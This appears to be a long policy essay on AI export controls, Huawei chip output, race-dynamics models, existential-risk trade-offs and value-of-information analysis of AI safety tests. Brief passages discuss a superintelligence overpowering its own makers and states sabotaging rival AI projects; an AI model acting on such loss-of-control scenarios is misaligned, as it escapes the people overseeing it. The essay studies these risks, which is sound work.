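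The United States has also begun to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented computing power. These companies could lawfully use American chips in data centres abroad, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls a "path of least resistance" around the controls. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on.

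### How much China can make for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its 2026 output would equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power, and Nvidia's would equal 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much computing power. The H100 first shipped in 2022. McGuire reached a similar figure from the two companies' published plans. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, its share would be about 4%.

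The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. The United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024, but Chinese firms had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks.

| Huawei chips made in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory of another type, probably Chinese |
| 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
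| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | Other smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high, since *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November.

Making the processors is also slow. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate that a Huawei AI chip takes about eight months to make, compared with three for a similar chip at TSMC. SMIC has lower yields than TSMC, so fewer of the chips on each wafer work. But SMIC is expanding. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027.

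Huawei has the customers. It expects AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Chinese factories can barely meet demand. While memory is this scarce, another order adds to Huawei's income, but that income can increase output only after years of investment. Whether a ban on selling chips backfires therefore depends partly on whether the limits on memory and chipmaking machines hold, because those limits stop Huawei from filling the gap the ban creates.

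Epoch AI's forecasts allow a rough estimate of when China's gains from the controls could exceed its losses. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be equivalent to 4.6 million H100s, over five times Huawei's entire production. By 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei might make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, but a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028 would already be nearly 20 million. So even if Huawei would have made no chips without the controls, China would probably still be producing less computing power in 2030 than it could otherwise have bought. The estimate leaves out smuggled and rented chips, which reduce the loss, and assumes that Beijing would have allowed the imports.

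Forecasts of what Chinese industry cannot do have been wrong before. The 2022 controls aimed to keep China's chipmakers from making circuits smaller, and therefore better, than the 14- or 16-nanometre class. But CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* reports that in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC.

### Smuggling and the performance of Chinese models

Nanos, Patel and Sherman traced 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips to China. That is equivalent to roughly a million H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking. The total exceeds Huawei's output for 2026, though the chips may have arrived over several years. McGuire reports that Huawei also obtained nearly three million processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside chips, that TSMC illicitly made for it in 2023 and 2024.

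American and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

Despite the shortage, the best Chinese model was only about two months behind the best public American one on general ability when its developer released it. Chinese developers still appear to rely on Nvidia's chips, however, so the small gap may not mean that the controls have failed. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei's own engineers could not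 complete the run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek also says access to computing power is its biggest constraint. Even where test scores are close, the two countries may also differ greatly in how many copies of a model they can run.

Supporters and opponents of the controls can use all of these facts.

| Fact | Case for the controls | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's AI chip revenue is up 60% | It still makes under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia | The controls gave it customers and money to invest |
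| Smugglers bring in many chips | Buyers take the risk because they have no good substitute | The controls are too leaky to be worth their cost |
| Chinese models are only months behind | Their developers relied on American chips | Four years of controls have bought very little time |
| Beijing refused most H200s | China would build its own industry anyway | China has stopped relying on American chips, so the threat to withhold them has lost force |

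The facts fit both arguments because they describe only what happened under the controls. The two sides disagree about what would have happened without them, which nobody can observe, so each relies on an assumption. The controls seem mostly harmful to China if one assumes Huawei would have grown almost as fast anyway, and mostly helpful if one assumes Nvidia would have kept 90% of the market.

Better evidence may come in 2027, when the memory stockpile should be gone and Chinese companies will find it harder to rent American chips. If Chinese models then fall further behind, it will mean that a shortage of computing power holds them back and that the earlier leaks hid the effect. If a Chinese company instead trains a leading model entirely on Chinese chips with Chinese memory, the case for the controls will be much weaker. Neither result would show what happens after 2030.

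### Falling computing needs

Rules based on computing power also weaken with time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The cost fell because chips became cheaper and better algorithms halved the computation needed about every nine months.

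As training becomes more efficient, a rule that applies above a fixed amount of computation misses increasingly capable models. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose the computation needed to match a given model halves every nine months, as it did for image recognition. Three years later, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a sixteenth of the computation, about 6 × 10^24 operations, and would not have to report it. The government can lower the threshold, but it would have to watch many more people, most of them harmless.

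Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The *access effect* is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders usually stay ahead and encounter new dangers first. Governments can therefore still find the most advanced developers by looking for the largest users of chips. That helps less if the danger comes from an absolute level of ability. A model good enough to help someone make a pathogen stays dangerous after better models appear, and limits on computing power only delay the spread of such models.

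Chip controls could slow China's largest developers but speed up the spread of dangerous abilities. If a chip shortage leads Chinese engineers to discover cheaper training methods and publish them, small groups everywhere will need fewer chips to build a dangerous model. This effect may be small because, as Sastry and colleagues note, developers already have very strong reasons to look for better algorithms.

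### Power over the supply

Limits on chips also give power to whoever sets them. Sastry and colleagues warn that a government could use control over computing power to suppress dissent, and that large companies could try to use the rules against their competitors. A measure that keeps dangerous AI away from many small groups could still do net harm if it lets one government or a few companies dominate everyone else.

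Recent American policy shows how much discretion officials have over chip exports. H200s bound for China passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff on them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. According to ABC News, President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. This suggests that officials will also use control over chips to raise money and manage diplomacy, though that is far from tyranny.

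Sastry and colleagues propose safeguards such as judicial review, public reports and limiting the rules to large-scale AI computing. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, so rules limited in this way could leave nearly all other computing alone. Sastry and colleagues also discuss chips that would start a very large training run only after several parties had approved it. This would prevent any one party from acting alone, but would also let each party block useful work.

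## Does racing to build advanced AI first reduce the danger or increase it?

Chip controls are meant to preserve a lead by slowing a rival down. A country or company can also try to stay ahead by moving faster. The usual argument for this is that somebody will build very powerful AI sooner or later, so it should be somebody careful. A long lead would give that developer time for safety work. But a developer may have to skip tests to get the lead, and its rivals may then skip theirs.

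Whether racing reduces the danger depends mainly on whether the leader would use its lead to work on safety or whether the race would use up that lead. Two people can agree that an uncontrolled AI would be a catastrophe and that no dictatorship should own a controlled one, yet disagree about racing because they expect different behaviour from the leader.

The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent, because it suggests that a leader can find new reasons to hurry after its rival is defeated. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) recounts that the physicist Edward Teller realised in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but physicists went on worrying until the first test in July 1945. The United States had built the bomb partly out of fear that Germany would build one, yet it went ahead with the test two months after Germany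 surrendered. It was still at war with Japan, so this is not a clean case of a leader with nobody to fear.

### How much caution a lead buys

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of such a race. Each team has a capability *c*, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, because caution slows a team down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Only the winner's caution then matters. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

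A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams each know the other's capability. Complete precautions would take ten months, the leader is four months ahead (a lead of 0.4 in the model's units), and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, for an expected payoff of about 0.1. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.8), also 0.1, to the follower. The follower therefore gains nothing by overtaking, and the leader has no reason to choose a safety level below 0.5. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of eight months,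 the leader would take every precaution.

In this model, the leader uses its lead to take safety precautions, and a longer lead makes everyone safer. But the lead may be short, and if the teams are level, the winner takes no precautions.

The danger also depends on what the teams know. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each of *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. Let *μ* be the highest possible capability, with every value from 0 to *μ* equally likely. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cut adds *ε* of risk only if the team wins, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). When *μ* is large, capability mostly decides the race and cutting safety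 barely raises a team's chance of winning, so teams are careful.

The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Highest capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

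In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. For a team in that position, cutting caution certainly reduces safety but, on average, only slightly raises its chance of winning. A team that knows a rival is just behind it knows that a little less caution will decide the race. The last row shows that knowing everything isn't always worse than knowing only one's own capability. If the teams dislike each other less, a leader that can see it is well ahead can be more cautious.

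This result weakens the case for making AI safer by having rivals watch each other, but the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Two governments that want to stop racing need to monitor each other's data centres to check that both have stopped, and in that case the same information could lower the risk.

The model also leaves out the decision a government actually faces, which is whether to put more resources into going faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Splitting the same resources among more firms makes the industry faster and its AGI more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving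 every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make that AGI more or less likely to be disastrous, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be. Waiting normally becomes more valuable as the potential harm from a mistake grows, but in this model the prospect of coming second cancels that effect.

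### When better safety technology raises the risk

Stafford and colleagues found that research that makes AI safer can backfire in a race. Their model has two states competing to use a dangerous technology, each with a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 that rises by chance. In each period a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by *e*, which is again the enmity and is always below 1.

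In one example, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. Each use of a weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. The states' choices then depend on the risk of using the most powerful version.

| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | Safest behaviour that is stable |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Both states use it straight away |
| About 17–20% | The laggard waits; the leader uses a weaker version; both use their most powerful versions if the laggard catches up |
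| Above about 20% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use a weaker version |

Suppose researchers cut the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16%. With the other values Stafford and colleagues use, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because two states that had been waiting now rush ahead. This is *risk compensation*, in which people take more risks when an action becomes safer, as when drivers speed up because they have better brakes.

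Further improvements lower the risk again. But even if the most powerful version became as safe as the weaker one, at 5%, the overall risk would be a little over 5%, slightly higher than when the most powerful version was too dangerous to use.

Safety research reduces the danger, as expected, when the states already use the most powerful version at every stage, because they cannot become any more reckless. This is more likely when the states are very hostile to each other. In a bitter race, a government should therefore be more willing to share safety methods with its rival, though most governments would instinctively do the opposite. In a milder race, researchers could wait until a method reduces the risk substantially, or work on making the weaker versions safer.

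The model also implies that a longer lead is not always better. As *Safety Not Guaranteed* explains, a laggard that is far behind, or that only mildly dislikes losing, holds back until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. But a laggard that hates losing and is capable enough to have a chance will gamble on a technology it barely understands. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk because the laggard can compete without gambling. By this logic, chip controls could make a race safer if they leave China too far behind to have a chance, but more dangerous if they leave it six months behind and determined not to lose.

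Both race models leave out a lot. Their numbers have no units that anyone could measure in a real company, and Stafford and colleagues assume that mastering the technology makes it perfectly safe, though they get similar results without that assumption. The models are useful for finding the conditions under which an intuition fails.

### Time spent in danger

The danger discussed so far comes from building the AI. But the world is also dangerous without it, and people who want to go faster often argue that AI would help prevent pandemics or nuclear war. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish these two kinds of risk. A *standing risk* (they call it state risk) comes from living at a given level of technology, for example in a world with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. A *transition risk* comes from developing something new.

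Moving faster reduces the total standing risk. If humanity passes through a dangerous stage of technology twice as fast, it spends half as long there and bears half the risk. Stopping does not remove the risk, because even a small yearly risk makes disaster nearly certain if it lasts forever. The benefit of a modest acceleration can still be small. In one example with a standing risk of about 0.1% a year, suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises the probability of long-term survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%.

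Faster development can raise or lower the total transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power *ζ* (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^*ζ* and halves the number of years, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(*ζ* − 1). If *ζ* is 1, speed makes no difference. If it is 0.5, the total falls by 29%, and if it is 2, the total doubles. These figures assume that safety policy doesn't change in response.

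For AI, the value of *ζ* probably depends on how much safety work needs time rather than money. Developers who train one generation of models at a time can learn from its failures before starting the next. They lose that chance if they develop two generations at once, which suggests a value above 1. But the value may be lower if AI systems can also do safety research, so that it speeds up along with everything else.

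Suppose the world faces a standing risk of 1% a year until advanced AI arrives and removes it. This risk adds up to 9.6% on a slow route that takes ten years (1 − 0.99^10) and 4.9% on a fast route that takes five. If the transition itself carries a 5% risk on the slow route, the chance of getting through safely is 0.904 × 0.95, or about 85.9%. The fast route's chance is 0.951 × (1 − its transition risk), which is higher only if its transition risk is below about 9.7%, so hurrying could nearly double the transition risk and still be the better choice.

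That is a fairly generous allowance, but it depends on the assumptions.

| Standing risk per year | What advanced AI does to it | Highest transition risk at which haste pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Removes it | 5.5% |
| 1% | Halves it | 7.4% |
| 1% | Removes it | 9.7% |
| 3% | Removes it | 18.4% |

A race could also raise the standing risk while it lasts, for instance by bringing two nuclear powers closer to war. If the race raised the yearly risk from 1% to 3% for the five years of the fast route, that route would be slightly worse than the slow one even if its transition were perfectly safe.

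Trammell and Aschenbrenner are mostly optimistic about speed. As people grow richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they become willing to pay more for safety. Yearly risk may then rise for a while before falling, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

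Their result is about speeding up all technology, so it doesn't show that speeding up AI alone is safe. AI might then arrive before the tools for controlling it. They show that if protective measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology speeds up, the chance of long-term survival can fall to zero. They also assume that governments respond sensibly to risk. Carl Shulman, who had worked on the race model with Armstrong and Bostrom, raised an objection in an online discussion of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He said that fear of being conquered can drive countries to take terrible risks however rich they are, which is a serious objection when the question is about an arms race.

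### The case for a national lead

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is also among the best-known advocates of an American lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as writing that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". If that is true and China will build it regardless, American restraint would give China that advantage. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended trying to reach AGI first through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

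People can want a lead in AI without wanting a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before others. A country that races in this sense avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. It won't use its lead to work on safety, because that would delay reaching AGI. Anyone who wants the lead in order to slow down later needs a government or company that will change its priorities at the right moment, probably while its rival is catching up.

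Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumptions and argue that they make racing self-defeating. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear power, China has a strong reason to attack American data centres before the system is finished. A technology that could overpower a foreign army could also overpower its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have so much power that American democracy might not survive. The United States would have to avoid all three dangers to win.

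This is a good reply to somebody who thinks superintelligence would bring sudden, total dominance. It has less force against somebody who expects AI to make countries stronger gradually, as electricity did, because the danger of a pre-emptive attack is then smaller. But the benefit of coming first is then smaller too, which removes much of the reason to race.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, share the worry about bids for dominance but do not expect voluntary pauses to help. A country that tries to build superintelligence alone may lose control of the system or use it to dominate everyone else. Its rivals lose either way, so they have a reason to sabotage the project by hacking it or, if that fails, by bombing its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* and compare it to nuclear deterrence. They want governments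 to strengthen it by warning clearly what would provoke an attack, sharing some information about data centres, and building them far from cities. Countries would still compete in ordinary military and economic uses of AI and would cooperate to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists.

This kind of deterrence works only if rivals can detect a project and stop it in time. A country that mistakes an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance might start a war.

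### Would the racers stop if they could?

Katzke and Futerman call the situation between states a "trust dilemma", not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Invented payoffs for one country show the difference.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
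|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 3 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is above 3/7, or about 0.43. A treaty with inspections could raise *p* above that. If racing against a restrained rival were worth 12 instead of 6, the country would race at any value of *p*, even with proof that the rival had stopped. The threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing alone, so it could turn the second situation into the first.

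A similar dispute concerns companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among AI developers that progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, argued in 2025 that developers do not face a coordination problem. If he is right, most developers would want to keep going even if everyone else promised to stop, so a government would have to impose a slowdown instead of helping them agree on one.

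Companies' public statements are weak evidence on this point, because a company gives up nothing by offering to stop if everybody else does. Stronger evidence would be a company supporting a specific law that binds it, or slowing down on its own when that means losing customers.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter warns that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, according to Fortune (2026).

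The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who thinks a slowdown would be a mistake today could still sign, because the ability to slow down is useful to anyone who thinks they might need it later. A critic could answer that governments tend to use the powers they have. The US government could already hold back individual models. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But stopping one company's model doesn't slow its competitors, and may help them.

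Also in July, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its own plan for slowing development, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in the autumn. In September he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also pace the most advanced development and limit how fast AI systems could build their own successors. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Parekh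 (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this wait to itself.

Amodei opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The plan therefore relies on American companies having a long enough lead to wait without falling behind. If they waited 90 days and Chinese companies did not, one wait could use up the two-month lead on general ability. The 8 to 10 months that private tests suggest would cover about three waits. Presumably because the lead may be short, Amodei wants both export controls, which might lengthen it, and an agreement with China, which would make a long lead less necessary.

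Amodei admits a related tension in Anthropic's strategy. The company hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. This works best if Anthropic is ahead, but being ahead speeds up the whole field. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If so, at least one leader has used part of its lead for something other than speed, though the claim comes from the company's own chief executive.

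The plan's political prospects are uncertain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, to be more willing to regulate AI, though the White House may resist. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. According to the Axios report *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, usually at the expense of smaller competitors.

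Even if Sacks is right about who would profit, the plan could still reduce the danger. Large companies can pay for auditors and withstand delays more easily than start-ups can, so the law might well leave fewer developers at the frontier. In most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams mean less risk, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some conditions. But having fewer developers would also concentrate power, which is one of the dangers that Katzke and Futerman see in winning the race. Whether Sacks's objection counts against the plan therefore depends partly on whether one fears losing control of AI more than having a few people control it.

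## How much is it worth to find out the answer first?

The disputes over open weights, chip limits and racing all depend partly on facts that research could clarify. A government that does not know whether chip limits will slow a rival can decide now or pay for more evidence first. The *value of information* is how much the expected result of a decision improves if one learns something before making it. The research is worth no more than this, and it can be worth nothing even when it is accurate.

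### Perfect information

In the two-state model, with payoffs of +100 and −60, adopting the policy at even odds has an expected value of 20. Now suppose the government could learn the true answer before choosing. It would adopt the policy if the answer were yes, for a result of 100, and do nothing if the answer were no, for a result of 0. Its expected result would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is the improvement, 50 − 20 = 30. In general,

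EVPI = E[max V(*a*, θ)] − max E[V(*a*, θ)]

Here V(*a*, θ) is the value of action *a* when the true answer is θ, "max" picks the best action, and E averages over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term, the government picks an action after learning the answer, while in the second it has to pick one action for all answers. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) describes the difference as a loss from having to decide too early. In this example, the government adopts a harmful policy half the time, so the difference is 0.5 × 60 = 30.

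EVPI changes with *p*, the probability that the answer is yes.

| *p* | Best choice without information | Its expected value | Expected value with perfect information | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.35 | Do nothing | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 0.375 | Either | 0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.4 | Adopt | 4 | 40 | 36 |
| 0.5 | Adopt | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.95 | Adopt | 92 | 95 | 3 |

Perfect information is worth most at the switching probability, 0.375, where adopting the policy and doing nothing have equal expected value, rather than at 0.5, where the government is least sure of the answer. Below 0.375, the government does nothing, so information helps only by revealing a gain it would have missed. This benefit is worth 100*p*, which grows as *p* rises. Above 0.375, the government adopts the policy and information helps only by preventing harm, so its value is 60(1 − *p*), which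 shrinks as *p* rises.

Two advisers who put *p* at 0.35 and 0.40 recommend opposite policies, but they value research almost equally, at 35 and 36. People who narrowly disagree about a policy therefore have good reason to support the same study. Advisers who put *p* at 0.45 and 0.95 both recommend adopting the policy, but the first values the answer at 33 and the second at only 3.

### Studies that can be wrong

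Real research seldom settles a question. The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) has the same form as EVPI, except that the government learns the result of a particular study instead of the truth:

EVSI = E[max E[V(*a*, θ) | result]] − max E[V(*a*, θ)]

Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. At even odds, a "yes" result raises *p* to 0.8, which makes adopting the policy worth 160 × 0.8 − 60 = 68. A "no" result lowers *p* to 0.2. Adopting would be worth −28, so the government does nothing. The two results are equally likely, so the expected value with the study is 0.5 × 68 + 0.5 × 0 = 34. Without the study it is 20, so the study is worth 34 − 20 = 14.

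A study that is right four times out of five is worth 14 units, less than half the value of perfect information. In 40% of cases it prevents 60 units of harm, an average gain of 24. But in 10% of cases it wrongly leads the government to reject a policy that would have done 100 units of good, an average loss of 10.

| Accuracy of the study | Value at even odds |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 |
| 70% | 6 |
| 80% | 14 |
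| 90% | 22 |
| 100% | 30 |

A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing here, because the government would adopt the policy even after a "no" result. That result would lower *p* from 0.5 to 0.4, which is still above the switching probability.

A study is worth paying for if its expected value of sample information (EVSI) exceeds its cost. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is easier to calculate because it doesn't depend on how the study works. *Value of Information* (2017) points out that EVPI is an upper bound on the expected gain from any new information. A study that costs more than the EVPI therefore isn't worth paying for, however accurate it is.

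When a policy depends on several questions, answering one of them may achieve little. In the earlier example, a policy helps only if five independent things are true, each with a probability of 0.8, so the government should decline it. Learning whether all five are true would be worth 32.8. Learning about one is worth only 4.4, because finding that it is true raises the chance that all five are true only from 0.33 to 0.41, barely above the switching probability. Learning about two is worth 14, over three times as much. A research programme on chip limits that studied only smuggling might therefore look like a poor investment, while one that also studied Huawei's production could be a good one.

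### When information is worth nothing

Information has no value for a decision if no possible result would change the choice, which can happen when the decision-maker is already confident. With the payoffs above, a study that is right 80% of the time is worthless to anyone who puts *p* above about 0.71 or below about 0.13. At 0.95, a "no" result would lower *p* to 0.83, too little to change the choice.

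Finding out the answer can also be worth little because the choice is good either way. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that many strategies for reducing AI risk are beneficial whether advanced AI arrives soon or late. Better forecasts of its arrival would not change a decision to follow one of those strategies, though they could matter for plans that only make sense if it arrives soon. Sometimes the choice depends mostly on other considerations. If officials would keep chip limits as a bargaining tool whatever researchers found about their effects, the research could not improve that decision.

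Information that arrives after an irreversible decision is worth nothing for that decision. If a developer publishes a model's weights and a thorough study later finds that they did harm, the weights can't be recalled, though the study may help with the next release. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) cites Steven Callander's argument that an industry gains political power while officials are still learning about it, so by the time they know enough to regulate it well, they may no longer be able to.

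A researcher can check for these problems in advance by writing down each possible result and what the decision-maker would do after it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly advises people who design tests of AI models to specify which decisions depend on a test before building it.

### A test that could stop a release

One research question is whether a particular AI model, without its safeguards, could help a novice make a biological weapon. The answer could change whether a developer publishes the model's weights. According to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), publishing is clearly unsafe if tests without safeguards reveal dangerous capabilities. The developer may still be able to offer the model through its own servers, with restrictions, if its safeguards consistently make it refuse dangerous requests.

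Testing how often a model refuses requests helps in deciding whether to sell access to it, but is almost useless for deciding whether to publish its weights, because people who have the weights can easily remove the refusals.

The invented numbers used earlier for an open release show what the capability test might be worth. There was a 0.9 probability that attackers could not use the biological knowledge, in which case the release was worth +15, counting cyber and biology together. If they could use it, the release was worth −185. The expected value was −5, so the developer should withhold the model. If the developer could learn for certain whether attackers could use the knowledge, it would publish in 90% of cases and gain 15 units each time, so the answer is worth an average of 13.5 units over withholding.

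Real tests are less reliable, especially when they find nothing. Testers may miss some of what a model can do, so a test puts only a lower bound on the danger. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but catches only half of dangerous models. The developer would publish after a clean result, and the test would be worth 13.5 − 0.05 × 185, or about 4.3. If the test caught only a quarter of dangerous models, publishing after a clean result would have a slightly negative expected value. The developer would then withhold the model whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing.

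OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before publishing the weights, when a bad result could still have stopped the release. The same experiment a month later would have been worth nothing for that decision, because the weights would already have been public.

### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should do more research, even if it took no money or time. On one view of probability, a probability based on little evidence is as correct, relative to that evidence, as one based on a lot, so it is not clear why anyone should prefer the second. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts how the British statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a short proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who maximises it. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the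 Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

The study that is right 80% of the time illustrates the proof.

| | "Yes" result (probability 0.5) | "No" result (probability 0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the policy | 68 | −28 | 20 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best action in each column | 68 | 0 | 34 |

Without the study, the government has to pick one row for both columns, and the better row averages 20. With the study, it can pick the best entry in each column, for an average of 34. Picking column by column can never do worse, because the government is free to pick the same row every time. If *f*(*j*, *k*) is the value of action *j* after result *k*, multiplied by the probability of that result, then

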